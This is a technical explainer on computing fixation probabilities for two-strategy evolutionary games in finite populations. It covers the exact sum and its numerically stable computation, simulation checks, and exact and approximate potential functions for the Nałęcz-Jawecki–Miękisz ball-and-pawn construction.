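Multiplying exponentials means adding their exponents. Under the Fermi rule every ratio is an exponential, γ_j = exp(−w(f_A − f_B)), so the product of the first k ratios is

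P_k = exp(w × (total payoff disadvantage of A over states 1 to k))

In the stag hunt, the disadvantages of stag in the first three states are 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5, so the running totals are 1.5, 2.5 and 3.0. The total stays at 3.0 in state 4, where the payoffs are equal, then falls to 2.5, 1.5, 0, −2.0 and −4.5. These nine totals depend only on the game, so changing the selection strength changes only the w that multiplies them. At w = 2, a lone stag hunter takes over with probability below 0.001. The probabilities starting from three, four and five stag hunters are 0.148, 0.500 and 0.852, much closer to the sudden switch from 0 to 1 that the replicator equation predicts.

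For any game between two strategies, the payoff advantage is a straight line in j, and adding up the values of a straight line gives a quadratic:

P_k = exp(w[(d − b)k − (a − b − c + d)k(k + 1)/(2N)])

In a coordination game, the exponent is a downward-opening parabola that peaks near the equilibrium. The products are largest there, so one more A-player makes the most difference to which strategy wins. In a coexistence game, the parabola opens upwards and the products are smallest near the equilibrium, so changing the starting number of A-players in that region makes little difference.

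In 2006, Traulsen and colleagues obtained this sum for every selection strength and starting number, using total payoffs and no self-play. They then approximated the sum with an integral, which gives a compact formula in terms of the error function.

The linear rule has no such shortcut, because the logarithm of a ratio like (Δ_max − wΔ)/(Δ_max + wΔ) is not proportional to the payoff difference. The products still take only nine multiplications for ten players, but changing w means recomputing them all.

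### When the payoff difference is constant

The sum does have a simple closed form when A is ahead or behind by the same amount D in every state. This happens when a − b − c + d = 0. All the Fermi ratios then equal the same number, g = exp(−wD), the products are 1, g, g², g³ and so on, and the standard formula for a geometric series gives

ρ_j = (1 − g^j) / (1 − g^N)

If D = 0, then g = 1 and this becomes zero divided by zero, but the original sum still gives the neutral answer, j/N.

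The same formula applies to a gambler with a biased coin and a gene with a fixed reproductive advantage. Chakraborty derives it for the Moran process, where g = 1/r and r is the mutant's fitness relative to the rest of the population.

It also shows that population size affects advantageous and disadvantageous mutants very differently. With w = 0.2, a mutant that is always ahead by one unit has a 0.210 chance of taking over a population of ten, and its chance never drops below 0.181 however large the population. Once the mutant has a modest number of copies, it is very unlikely to disappear, so adding more players hardly lowers its chance. A mutant that is always behind by one unit has a chance of 0.035 in a population of ten, but less than one in a billion in a population of a hundred.

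### A Prisoner's Dilemma with twenty players

The Prisoner's Dilemma that Traulsen and colleagues used as their first example (a = 3, b = 1, c = 4, d = 2) is of this kind. A defector always earns exactly one more than a cooperator would against the same opponent.

Each of the twenty players adds up the payoffs from nineteen games, which alone would put a cooperator 19 points behind a defector. Players don't play against themselves, so a cooperator also faces one fewer cooperator than a defector does, which puts it another two points behind. The total difference is therefore 21 points in every state.

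With a selection strength of β = 0.01 (β is the paper's symbol for w), every ratio is exp(0.21) = 1.234. The chance that one cooperator takes over is

ρ_1 = (1.234 − 1) / (1.234²⁰ − 1) = 0.0036

A neutral mutant would take over with probability 0.05, about fourteen times the probability for a single cooperator. Even if half the population cooperates at the start, cooperation takes over only 11 percent of the time. A lone defector among nineteen cooperators takes over with probability 0.19.

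With average payoffs, β = 0.01 would correspond to w = 0.19, nearly the same as in the stag hunt above. Raising β to 0.05 would reduce the lone cooperator's chance of fixation to about 1.4 in a billion.

To check the theory, the researchers simulated 10,000 populations from each starting point for the stag hunt, this game and a Snowdrift game. All three games had twenty players and used the same four payoffs, 1 to 4, in different orders. The simulated points fell on the theoretical curves in all three games.

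For a lone cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma at β = 0.01, the formula predicts about 36 takeovers in 10,000 runs, and chance would typically move that count up or down by about 6. A difference that small is invisible on a graph that runs from 0 to 1, so the comparison would have revealed a serious mistake in the formulas but not a small one.

The curves for the stag hunt and the Snowdrift game came from the error-function formula, so the simulations of those games tested the approximation along with the theory. The simulations of the Prisoner's Dilemma tested only the theory. The paper gives an error of order 1/N² for all its closed formulas, but the one for the Prisoner's Dilemma is exact because it is the sum of a geometric series.

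### Running the recursion backwards

So far the game has determined the fixation probabilities. The recursion also works in the other direction. Given a list of fixation probabilities, it returns the ratios:

γ_j = (ρ_(j+1) − ρ_j) / (ρ_j − ρ_(j−1))

If the list rises at every step, all its differences are positive, so every γ_j is positive and some random walk has exactly those odds. Otherwise no such walk exists, because a walk's differences P_kρ_1 are always positive. *On the Stochastic Evolution of Finite Populations* (Chalub and Souza, 2016) proves that, for a general version of the Moran process, a list that starts at 0 and ends at 1 gives the fixation probabilities of some process if and only if it is strictly increasing, and that only one such process fits.

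In state j, their result also lets the difference ρ_j − ρ_(j−1) serve as the fitness of an A-individual, and ρ_(j+1) − ρ_j as the fitness of a B-individual.

Under the Fermi rule with a known w, the ratios also give the payoff differences, since f_A − f_B = −ln(γ_j)/w. In the stag hunt, the fixation probabilities starting from three, four and five stag hunters are 0.314, 0.458 and 0.601. The two increases are equal to within rounding, so γ_4 = 1 and the two strategies must have equal payoffs when there are four stag hunters.

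Not every increasing list comes from an ordinary game between pairs of players, though. Suppose the fixation probabilities in a population of ten are (j/10)², which gives 0.01, 0.04, 0.09 and so on. The ratios then fall from 3 to 5/3, 7/5 and eventually 19/17. With w = 0.2, strategy A's payoff must be 5.5 below the other strategy's when there is one A-player, 2.6 below when there are two and 0.6 below when there are nine. These values do not lie on a straight line, so no table of four payoffs can produce them. Chalub and Souza (2018), in *From fixation probabilities to d-player games*, showed that in the Wright–Fisher process, payoffs from games with enough players can approximate any pattern of relative fitness as closely as desired.

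The inverse calculation is sensitive to errors. In the 2018 paper, the recovered fitness becomes inaccurate where the fixation probabilities are nearly flat. The formula for γ_j has the same problem because it divides one small difference by another. Even without a flat stretch, the effect is considerable. Suppose someone estimates ρ_1 and ρ_2 for the stag hunt from 10,000 simulated populations each and uses them to calculate how far behind a lone stag hunter is. The true gap is 1.5, but the estimate has a standard error of about 0.35.

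The list has to rise only for walks with single steps and fixed odds. The 2016 paper shows that the Wright–Fisher process can produce any list whose intermediate values lie strictly between 0 and 1, including lists in which A is less likely to take over when it starts with more players. When fitness equals payoff, such a decrease is impossible in two-player games but possible in three-player games. The paper also gives an example of two Moran processes that each produce a rising list, although a population that alternates between them does not.

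### Computing the sum safely

A spreadsheet is enough for ten players. For larger populations or stronger selection, two details matter.

Reusing earlier products makes the formula faster to compute. A program that follows the formula literally calculates every product from scratch, which takes N(N − 1)/2 evaluations of the ratio. Since P_k is P_(k−1) times γ_k, a single loop needs only N − 1. In a population of 1,000, this means 999 evaluations instead of 499,500. Hindersin and colleagues found that computing time then grows in proportion to N and does not depend on the game or the selection strength.

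The other is the size of the numbers. Hindersin and colleagues give an example with twenty players, payoffs a = 1, b = 2, c = 3 and d = 4, and a selection strength of 100, where a single ratio is about 10⁸⁴. The payoff difference in this game is constant, so all the ratios are equally large, and the product of just four of them is too big for an ordinary computer number. For the stag hunt at w = 0.2, the calculation reaches the same limit at a population of about 8,900. The program may then divide infinity by infinity and return no answer, even for starting points where the true probability is an ordinary number.

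Logarithms solve this problem. Let L_k be the logarithm of P_k, computed as the sum of the logarithms of the first k ratios, and let M be the largest L_k. Replacing every P_k with exp(L_k − M) divides all the products by the same number, so the fixation probabilities do not change. The largest term is then exactly 1, and any term too small for the computer to represent is also too small to affect the total.

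Blanchard, Higham and Higham (2019), in *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions*, analysed the rounding errors of this method, which is common in machine learning. In standard double precision, exponentials overflow when the exponent exceeds about 710 and become zero below about −744. Subtracting the largest exponent from all of them avoids the overflow, and they found it gives about the same accuracy as the direct formula. The softmax function, which divides each exponential by the sum of them all, gives exactly the differences ρ_(k+1) − ρ_k. For the direct formula, their bound on the relative error of each difference is about (N + 3) × 10⁻¹⁶, so even with a million players the summation leaves about ten correct digits.

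They also examined a possible loss of accuracy when the largest exponent is negative. With fixation probabilities, the largest exponent can't be negative, because P_0 = 1 and so L_0 = 0.

In a stag hunt with 10,000 players and w = 0.2, a lone stag hunter's chance of taking over is about 10⁻³⁵⁰, which the computer will round to zero. If the size of such a number matters, the program should report its logarithm, −M − ln(sum of all exp(L_k − M)). Rounding also makes it better to calculate ρ_B from the last product than as 1 − ρ_(N−1). If ρ_B is 10⁻²⁰, the computer stores ρ_(N−1) as exactly 1, and the subtraction gives zero.

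### Testing the program

The quickest test is to set w = 0, which should make every ratio 1 and every fixation probability j/N. This catches errors in the summation but not in the payoffs, which have no effect when w = 0.

The identity ρ_B/ρ_A = P_(N−1) is a stronger test, provided that the program doesn't use it to calculate ρ_B. One can calculate ρ_B separately by swapping the names of the strategies, so that a trades places with d and b with c, and running the program again. The new ρ_A should equal the old ρ_B. For the stag hunt, both should be 0.0320. If a programmer mistakenly starts the products with γ_0 instead of γ_1, the program still passes the neutral test, but it gives ρ_A = 0.0516 and P_9 = 1. These values imply that ρ_B is also 0.0516, while the run with swapped names gives 0.0187.

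Solving the original N − 1 equations as a matrix problem provides another check. Hindersin and colleagues recommend using a solver designed for matrices with nonzero entries only on and next to the diagonal, which keeps the computing time proportional to N. This method uses the transition probabilities rather than their ratios, so it can reveal a mistake in deriving γ_j. The matrix approach also works for the Wright–Fisher process, though more slowly.

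Existing software provides an independent check. *EGTtools* (2023) introduced an open-source library for evolutionary game theory, written in C++ and Python, and its documentation lists a function that calculates fixation probabilities under pairwise comparison. A disagreement is not necessarily an error, since the two programs may treat self-play or average payoffs differently.

### What simulation can and cannot confirm

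Simulation is the most independent check because it doesn't use the recursion. The program starts with one stag hunter, follows the copying rule until the population is uniform, and repeats. The share of runs that end with only stag hunters estimates ρ_A.

A simulation can skip most rounds because they leave the population unchanged. With one stag hunter among ten players, for example, the population changes in only 9 percent of rounds. Hindersin and colleagues use this shortcut to speed up their simulations of the Moran process. To estimate fixation probabilities, the simulation draws a gain with probability 1/(1 + γ_j) and otherwise a loss. A simulation meant to check the transition probabilities themselves should include every round, because the shortcut assumes that the ratios γ_j are correct.

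Choosing the number of runs is harder. If the true probability is p, the standard error after n runs is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. For ρ_A = 0.0786 and 10,000 runs, this is 0.0027, so an estimate between about 0.073 and 0.084 would be unremarkable. That is precise enough to confirm that a lone stag hunter does worse than a neutral mutant, but far too coarse to distinguish the Fermi rule from the linear rule, whose values for ρ_A differ by only 0.0001. Reducing the standard error to the size of that difference would take about seven million runs for each rule.

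Hindersin and colleagues suggest a way to choose the number of runs automatically. The user picks a margin of error ε and an acceptable probability δ of exceeding it. The program does an initial batch of at least 100 runs, then continues until the number of runs exceeds p(1 − p)/(δε²), using its current estimate of p. The rule comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance and is therefore very cautious, as they acknowledge. Estimating ρ_A in the stag hunt to within 0.01 with 95 percent confidence takes about 14,500 runs under this rule, compared with about 2,800 under the usual normal approximation.

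But the rule can also stop the simulation much too early when takeovers are rare. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with β = 0.01, there is a 70 percent chance that none of the first 100 lone cooperators takes over. The estimate of p is then zero, which makes the required number of runs zero too, so the program stops and reports that cooperation can never take over, however small a margin of error the user chose. Requiring a minimum number of takeovers as well as a minimum number of runs would prevent this. With a takeover probability of 0.0036, reaching 100 takeovers would take about 28,000 runs on average.

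## Building a potential function that gives the exact answer

The exact sum shows that a lone stag hunter has a 7.9 percent chance of taking over, but it is hard to see why from a list of ten products. A ball drifting along a line is easier to picture. One curve describes all the pushes on the ball, and an area calculated from that curve gives its chance of finishing at either end. Nałęcz-Jawecki and Miękisz showed how to construct this model for any game between two strategies so that the ball's chances exactly match the population's.

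### A ball on a slope

Take a function φ on the interval from 0 to 1, and let a ball at position X move according to

dX = −½φ′(X) dt + dW

The term dW is Brownian motion. In a short time dt, it shifts the ball by a random amount with mean zero and variance dt. The other term pushes the ball downhill at a speed equal to half the slope of φ. The ball stops when it reaches 0 or 1. According to Nałęcz-Jawecki and Miękisz, Foster and Young introduced such equations to game theory in 1990.

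Let ρ(x) be the chance that a ball starting at x stops at 1. The argument is the same as for the random walk: the chance now must equal the average of the chances a moment later. During dt, the drift changes ρ by −½φ′ρ′ dt on average, and the random shaking changes it by ½ρ″ dt. These must add up to zero, so

ρ″ = φ′ρ′

Dividing by ρ′ shows that the logarithm of ρ′ changes at the same rate as φ, so ρ′ is a constant times e^φ. Since ρ(0) = 0 and ρ(1) = 1, integrating gives

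ρ(x) = (area under e^φ from 0 to x) / (area under e^φ from 0 to 1)

Adding a constant to φ multiplies both areas by the same factor, so only differences in φ matter. If φ has a hill in the middle, most of the area lies under the hill. A walk that starts at the left foot of the hill has little area to its left, so it has little chance of reaching 1.

### The pawn that follows the ball

So far this is a standard result about continuous motion, and a population of ten doesn't move continuously. The link is a second object, a pawn, which stands only on the population states 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. The ball and the pawn start on the same state. Whenever the ball reaches a different state, the pawn jumps there. (Brownian paths are so jagged that the ball crosses its starting point many times just after leaving it, but those crossings don't move the pawn.)

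The ball can't pass a state without touching it, so the pawn always moves by exactly one step. At each jump the pawn and the ball are in the same place, and the ball's future path depends only on its current position. The pawn's next move therefore depends only on its current state, which makes its path a birth-death chain. The pawn also reaches 0 or 1 at the same instant as the ball, so the two have the same fixation probability from every population state, and the ball's area formula holds for both.

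The argument so far is exact and doesn't rely on a large population or weak selection. We still need to choose φ so that the pawn moves with the same odds as the number of A-players in the game.

### The test for exactness

Suppose the pawn has just arrived at state j. It will move again when the ball reaches j − 1 or j + 1, whichever comes first. This is the original problem on a shorter interval, so the same formula applies:

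chance of moving up = (area over the left cell) / (area over both cells)

chance of moving down = (area over the right cell) / (area over both cells)

All these areas lie under e^φ. The preprint by Nałęcz-Jawecki and Miękisz has a misprint in its formula for the probability of moving down. The integral in the numerator runs over both cells, which would make a downward move certain. It should run over only the right cell, so that the probabilities of moving up and down add up to one.

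Dividing the second chance by the first gives the pawn's backward-forward ratio. The potential is exact if this equals the ratio of the game in every mixed state:

(area under e^φ over the cell to the right of j) / (area over the cell to the left of j) = γ_j, for j = 1, …, N − 1

A large area on the left makes a move to the right more likely, and the ruler from the gambling argument helps explain why. On that ruler, the gap between marks j and j + 1 had length P_j, and the biased walk became a fair one. The factor e^φ stretches the interval in the same way, and the area over a cell is its stretched length. A fair walker between two cells is more likely to cross the shorter one first, which is the right cell when the left area is larger.

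The test is necessary as well as sufficient. If a potential gives the right fixation probability from every starting state, the cell areas are proportional to the differences ρ_(j+1) − ρ_j, and the ratio of neighbouring differences is γ_j. A potential that fails the test can still be right for one starting state if its errors cancel, so agreement on ρ_A alone doesn't prove that a potential is exact.

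### A potential always exists

The test fixes the area over each cell in terms of the area over the previous one. Multiplying the conditions together, the area over cell i must be P_(i−1) times the area over the first cell. The easiest way to arrange this is to make the potential constant on each cell:

φ(x) = ln P_(i−1) for x in cell i

The area over cell i is then P_(i−1)/N. The factors 1/N cancel, and the area formula becomes the exact sum, term by term.

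For the stag hunt under the Fermi rule with w = 0.2, the ten heights are 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0, −0.4 and −0.9. The potential rises in steps to its maximum between x = 0.3 and x = 0.5, then falls in steps to below its starting level. The total area is 1.2718 and the first cell has area 0.1, so a lone stag hunter takes over with probability 0.1/1.2718 = 0.0786, as before.

Like the exact sum, the recipe requires only that the ratios γ_j be positive, so it also covers games with more than two players at a time. Nałęcz-Jawecki and Miękisz give a three-player example in which an A-player earns 4 if its two co-players use the same strategy as each other, a B-player earns 17 if its co-players use different strategies, and payoffs are otherwise zero. In a population of ten, A earns more than B on average when there are one or nine A-players, and less when there are two to eight. The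 step potential therefore drops after the first cell, climbs until the ninth and drops again at the tenth.

A step function has no slope at a jump, so the ball's equation needs interpretation there. Inside a cell the potential is flat, and the ball wanders freely. At state j the potential jumps by ln γ_j, and the ball behaves as if a biased coin toss sent it right with probability 1/(1 + γ_j) and left otherwise, the same probabilities as in the original walk.

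### An older version of the same idea

Probability theorists had this construction well before 2018, from studying Sinai's walk, a random walk on the integers in which the odds at each site are set at random before the walk begins and then stay fixed. In *The limits of Sinai's simple random walk in random environment*, Hu and Shi (1998) gave such a walk a step potential whose jumps are the logarithms of the backward-forward ratios. They let a ball move in that potential, recorded its position each time it had travelled one unit from the last recorded position, and proved that the recorded positions follow the same probabilities as the walk. They noted that the result was already known, and Singh, in *Limiting behavior of a diffusion in an asymptotically stable environment*, credits it to a 1985 paper by Schumacher.

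The technique of reading a discrete walk off a continuous path is called Skorokhod embedding. Its simplest case is the neutral pawn, which follows a fair random walk. *Some Estimates for Planar Random Walk and Brownian Motion* obtains this walk by recording the position of a free Brownian path each time it has moved one unit from the last recorded position. The survey *The Skorokhod embedding problem and its offspring* lists walks in random environments among the technique's many applications.

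Nałęcz-Jawecki and Miękisz describe their potential as a new concept and cite none of this work. Their paper adds to it by letting the potential take any shape inside a cell and by applying the result to evolutionary stability. But the older work proves the central claim, that a ball can reproduce an uneven walk exactly, more fully than the short argument in their paper.

Hu and Shi used the embedding to turn theorems about the ball into theorems about the walk. Sinai had found that, after n steps, his walk is typically about (log n)² sites from its start, much less than the √n of a fair walk, because it spends so long in deep valleys of the potential. Hu and Shi worked out how far the ball strays from this typical distance over time, and the embedding gave them the same result for the walk.

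The exact answer depends on building the ball's potential as a staircase from the walk's own ratios. Geng, Gradinaru and Tindel (2024), in *A coupling between random walks in random environments and Brox's diffusion*, compared Sinai's walk on an ever finer lattice with a ball whose potential is a Brownian path instead, so the two processes agree only in the limit. They proved that the gap between certain averages shrinks at least as fast as δ^(1/17), where δ sets the fineness of the lattice. Making δ a million times smaller reduces this bound by a factor of only 2.3, but they expect the true rate to be better.

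### Many potentials fit the same walk

The test restricts only the area under the curve over each cell. Curves with different shapes can have the same area, so a walk has infinitely many exact potentials.

Nałęcz-Jawecki and Miękisz construct a continuous potential by making it a straight line on each cell. They choose the heights at x = 0 and x = 1/N freely, then use the test to find the remaining heights one at a time. At each step, exactly one height gives the required area, because raising the right end of a cell with the left end fixed increases the area steadily from zero without limit.

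The free choice at the start can make the potential zigzag even when the walk is neutral. Every γ_j is then 1, so all cells must have the same area. If the line is level on the first cell, it stays level throughout. But if it rises from 0 to 0.5 on the first cell, it must fall back to 0 on the second to give the same area, rise to 0.5 again on the third, and keep alternating all the way across. With ten players, the ball then drifts left at speed 2.5 in the first cell, right at the same speed in the second, and so on, even though the pawn's walk is fair.

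The stag hunt behaves similarly. Both rows below give the heights of an exact potential for the Fermi rule with w = 0.2, with straight lines between the points:

| x | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level first cell | 0 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0 | 0 | −0.86 | −0.94 |
| Sloping first cell | 0 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0 | −0.46 | −1.01 |

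Both rows give the same fixation probability from every population state. The first has a dip between 0.2 and 0.3, where the ball drifts towards more stag hunting even though hare hunters earn more there. The second looks like a smooth hill that peaks at the equilibrium.

The slope inside a single cell therefore does not show which strategy is ahead. Nałęcz-Jawecki and Miękisz suggest judging whether a rare mutant is at a disadvantage by checking whether the potential rises at the end of the interval, using differences between neighbouring points instead of derivatives. But their construction leaves the height difference over the first cell to choice. In the first row of the table it is zero, although a lone stag hunter is 1.5 behind. Comparing the areas over the first two cells avoids this problem, because the second area is larger exactly when γ_1 is greater than 1.

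Potentials that give the same probabilities can still give different times. In the neutral zigzag, the ball takes 0.0119 units of time on average to reach a neighbouring state from a low point, but only 0.0085 from a high point. On a level potential it takes 0.01 from every state. Hu and Shi found that, for any given step potential, the time between the pawn's moves has the same distribution in every state. Even then, the ball's travel time doesn't include the rounds in which no one switches strategy.

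### Straight lines

When γ is the same in every state, the area of each cell must be γ times the area of the cell before it. A straight line φ with slope N ln γ meets this condition, because φ rises by ln γ from one cell to the next, which multiplies e^φ by γ. This potential is exact for any population size and any strength of selection.

If strategy A is always one unit ahead in a population of ten under the Fermi rule with w = 0.2, then ln γ = −0.2 and the potential is φ(x) = −2x. The ball drifts to the right at a constant speed of 1. Its chance of reaching 1 from x = 0.1 is

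ρ_A = (1 − e^(−0.2)) / (1 − e^(−2)) = 0.210

which is the value from the geometric series. The area under an exponential curve and the sum of a geometric series give the same formula here.

### The tent

Under the stronger-wins rule in a coordination game, γ is κ = (1 + w)/(1 − w) below the equilibrium and 1/κ above it. Combining two straight lines gives the potential that Nałęcz-Jawecki and Miękisz propose:

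φ(x) = −(N ln κ) |x − x*|

This function is tent-shaped, with its peak at the equilibrium. In the stag hunt with ten players and w = 0.1, κ is 1.222 and the equilibrium x* = 0.4 is a population state. From left to right, the area of each successive cell grows by a factor of κ before the peak and shrinks by the same factor after it. The two cells that meet at the peak are mirror images, so their areas are equal, as γ_4 = 1 requires. The function passes the test everywhere and gives ρ_A = 0.0795, the same value as the exact sum.

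The tent is exact only if Nx* is a whole number, a condition that the paper omits. Suppose the payoff for hunting hare is 1.75 instead of 2. The equilibrium moves to 0.35, which puts the peak of the tent in the middle of the fourth cell. The area over that cell should be 1.222 times the area over the third, but the ratio is only 1.161 because the tent bends inside the fourth cell. The total area is therefore too small and the fixation probability too large, at 0.0893 instead of the 0.0885 given by the walk.

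Under stronger wins, all that matters is which type is ahead in each state. For any hare payoff strictly between 1.5 and 2, stag hunters are behind in states 1 to 3 and ahead from state 4, so the walk gives 0.0885 throughout that range. The tent's peak, however, moves with the equilibrium, and its answer falls from 0.0984 when hunting hare earns 1.55 to 0.0814 when it earns 1.95. A step potential depends only on the ratios, so its answer does not change over this range.

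### The parabola

Under the Fermi and linear rules, the push on the population grows with the payoff difference, which is a straight line in x. A natural guess for the potential is therefore a parabola with its top at the equilibrium. For the stag hunt, the Fermi rule with w = 0.2 and the linear rule with w = 0.3 lead to the same one:

φ(x) = −5(x − 0.4)²

Nałęcz-Jawecki and Miękisz point out that the parabola fails the test. At j = 1, the area over the right cell divided by the area over the left cell is 1.3465, but the linear rule requires 1.3529 and the Fermi rule 1.3499.

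Under the Fermi rule, the error arises because the parabola changes height within each cell. Its heights at the centres of the first two cells, −0.6125 and −0.3125, differ by 0.3, which is exactly ln γ_1, and the same agreement holds for every pair of neighbouring cells. If each cell kept the height of its centre throughout, the result would be the step potential, shifted by a constant. However, the average of e^φ over a cell differs slightly from its value at the centre. The average is about 0.1 percent higher in the first cell, where the curve is steep, and about 0.2 percent lower in the second, which is closer to the top, so the ratio of the second average to the first is too small. The linear rule introduces an additional error because ln γ_j is not linear in j.

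Every potential gives the exact answer for the walk it defines. The parabola's walk corresponds to a game very close to the stag hunt. Under the Fermi rule with w = 0.2, a ratio of 1.3465 means a lone stag hunter earns 1.49 less than the hare hunters, instead of 1.5 less. Nałęcz-Jawecki and Miękisz call this an auxiliary model and argue that its fixation probabilities are close to the true ones when the population is large and selection is weak.

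### Other things called potentials

Several other functions in this field have the same name, and some of them behave quite differently.

In probability theory, the word "potential" is connected with harmonic functions. A function of the state is harmonic if its value in each mixed state equals its average value after the next change. As the process runs, the values of such a function form a martingale, the mathematical term for a fair game. The fixation probability ρ_j and the position of mark j on the ruler are both harmonic.

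Keller and Uğurlu (2024), in *Fixation probability in Moran-like Processes on graphs*, use a martingale to find the fixation probability when γ has the same value g in every state. The harmonic function is g^j. From state j, the walk goes up with probability 1/(1 + g) and down with probability g/(1 + g), so the average after the next change is

(g^(j+1) + g × g^(j−1)) / (1 + g) = g^j

The optional stopping theorem states that a bounded fair game has the same expected value when it ends as when it began. The walk ends either at 0, where the function equals 1, or at N, where it equals g^N. Therefore

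g^j = (1 − ρ_j) × 1 + ρ_j × g^N

and solving for ρ_j gives the same formula as the geometric series, without any sum. If g = 1, the martingale to use is j itself, as in the fair gambling game. For a game in which the odds vary, one first has to find a harmonic function, and the direct way of doing that is to add up the products P_k.

Some authors call the martingale a potential. *Natural selection of mutants that modify population structure* (2021) constructs a function whose expected value doesn't change in a step, then calculates the chance of absorption from the function's starting and final values. *Fixation Maximization in the Positional Moran Process* (2022) uses the word for a quantity on a network that rises on average, and so isn't a martingale.

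The fixation probability can also be understood as a voltage. According to *Planar maps, random walks and circle packing* (2018), the chance that a random walk on a network reaches one terminal before another equals the voltage at its starting point when the first terminal is held at 1 and the other at 0. For the stag hunt, the network is a row of ten resistors with resistances P_0 to P_9. With one volt across the row, the voltage after the first resistor is 1/12.718, or 0.079 volts. Voltage is also called "potential", but here it corresponds to the fixation probability, not to φ. In the ball's version, e^φ is the resistance per unit of length, so φ is the logarithm of the slope of the voltage, up to an additive constant.

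Game theorists use "potential" for a different function, which Monderer and Shapley defined in 1996. It is a single function of all players' choices, and when one player switches strategy, it changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. For two stag hunters, it can be set to 3 when both hunt stag, 2 when both hunt hare and 0 when they choose differently. A player who leaves a joint stag hunt therefore loses 3, and one who gives up hare to hunt stag alone loses 2. *Evolutionary potential games on lattices* (Szabó and Borsos, 2015) reviews the uses of this function.

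Players who improve their payoffs move up the potential of a game, whereas the ball drifts down φ. The potential depends only on payoffs, not on the copying rule or the strength of selection. It is unique up to a constant, unlike φ. Any walk between two strategies has a φ, but many games have no potential. Monderer and Shapley proved that a game has one only if the payoff changes of the players who switch add up to zero around every loop of four switches.

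The main difference between the two potential functions is that Monderer and Shapley's describes incentives, while Nałęcz-Jawecki and Miękisz's describes the odds of a random walk. Nałęcz-Jawecki and Miękisz point to another difference, that theirs covers the whole interval and Monderer and Shapley's covers a discrete set of points. The two are closer under the Fermi rule, because ln P_k is then −w times the sum of A's payoff advantages up to state k. *Potential in population games* (Milchtaich, 2024) extends the game-theoretic idea to games in which a player's payoff depends on the strategy of the population as a whole.

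φ most closely resembles the fitness potential, which Chalub and Souza (2014), in *Fixation in large populations*, define as minus the integral of the logarithm of T⁺/T⁻, divided by the logarithm's largest absolute value. They multiply the potential by N and by that largest value, then use the same area formula as for the ball. But they derive the formula as an approximation to the exact sum for large populations, with error bounds, and require T⁺/T⁻ to vary smoothly with x. For the stag hunt under the Fermi rule, the function in their exponent is 4x − 5x². This is the parabola from above, shifted up by 0.8, so it fails the test for ten players.

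In *Fitness potentials and qualitative properties of the Wright-Fisher dynamics*, Chalub and Souza (2018) later gave the fitness potential a mechanical interpretation. They use it to calculate how much "work" a type needs to reach fixation, and infer a population's short-term and long-term behaviour from the potential's graph. Their interpretation also starts from a diffusion approximation rather than an exact match with a finite walk.

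### What the construction is good for

Nałęcz-Jawecki and Miękisz concede that their procedure is "by no means easier" numerically than computing the fixation probabilities directly. It can even be harder. Finding an exact potential requires all the ratios γ_j, and the products of these ratios already determine the fixation probabilities. The step potential is the list of products in another form, and the piecewise-linear version requires solving an extra equation for every cell.

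The method is useful when one can guess the potential. Comparing the walk's average step and its variance with the ball's equation often suggests a simple curve, and the cell-ratio test then shows whether that curve is exact and, if not, how far off it is. When selection is weak, the curve's average height is enough to determine whether a mutant does better than a neutral one, as the paper's mean-potential law describes.

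A curve on a fixed interval also makes it easy to compare populations of different sizes. In the stag hunt with w = 0.2, the parabola's height is proportional to N. With ten players, φ rises by 0.8 from all hare to the equilibrium, so e^φ is a little more than twice as large at the equilibrium as at all hare. With a hundred players, φ rises by 8 and the factor is about 3,000. Almost all the area then lies around the equilibrium, and very little lies in the first cell, which determines a lone stag hunter's chance of fixation.

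## Smooth potentials and the error they carry

The parabola φ(x) = −5(x − 0.4)² narrowly fails the cell-ratio test. For ten players and w = 0.2, it gives a lone stag hunter a 0.0788 chance of taking over, compared with 0.0786 from the exact sum. At w = 2, the corresponding parabola gives 0.00132, about 51 percent above the exact 0.00087. A smooth curve can therefore approximate the sum very well or poorly, and there are ways to tell which without computing the sum.

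### Guessing the curve from one step

The ball drifts at speed −½φ′, while random shaking adds variance at rate 1. Its drift divided by its variance is therefore −½φ′. If the walk is to behave like the ball, the same should hold for the mean μ and variance σ² of a single step, which gives the recipe of Nałęcz-Jawecki and Miękisz:

φ′ = −2μ/σ²

In the stag hunt under the linear rule with w = 0.3, each round in which someone switches raises the number of stag hunters with probability ½ + 0.05(5x − 2) and otherwise lowers it. Each switch moves x by 0.1, so the mean step is 0.01(5x − 2) and the variance is very nearly 0.01. The slope is φ′ = −2(5x − 2) = −10(x − 0.4), which integrates to the parabola above. Under the Fermi rule with population size N and selection strength w, the stag hunt's parabola is −2.5Nw(x − 0.4)².

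The recipe also works where no exact sum exists. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Variable Games in Structured Populations* (2026) uses it for players on a network, where the odds of gaining an A-player depend on who is next to whom as well as on j. The paper works out the mean and variance of the change in A's share, then solves the ball's equation. *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks* (2026) does the same for networks whose links can join more than two players, and calculates the variance as if there were no selection. In *Large Fluctuations and Fixation in Evolutionary Games*, Assaf and Mobilia (2010) similarly motivate approximations by noting that the exact formulas are unwieldy and don't extend to processes that jump several states at once, or to games with more than two strategies.

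### The error-function formula is the same estimate

The integral with which Traulsen and colleagues replaced the exact Fermi sum in 2006 leads to the same parabola. If A's payoff advantage in state j is 2uj + 2v, their result is

ρ_j ≈ (erf(ξ_j) − erf(ξ_0)) / (erf(ξ_N) − erf(ξ_0)), with ξ_j = √(w/u) × (uj + v)

The error function erf(z) is 2/√π times the area under exp(−y²) from 0 to z. In the stag hunt the advantage is 0.5j − 2, so u = 0.25 and v = −1. With w = 0.2 this gives ξ_j = √5(j/10 − 0.4), whose square is 5(x − 0.4)². The error functions therefore measure areas under exp(φ) for the same parabola, and the two methods give the same number for every starting point.

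The exact sum is the midpoint rule for this integral. The midpoint rule cuts the area under a curve into strips and estimates each strip's area as its width times the curve's height at its centre. The parabola matches the step potential at the centre of every cell, apart from a constant that cancels, so the ten products P_k are the heights of the smooth curve exp(φ) at those points. The midpoint rule normally approximates an integral, but here the sum is exact and the integral is the approximation.

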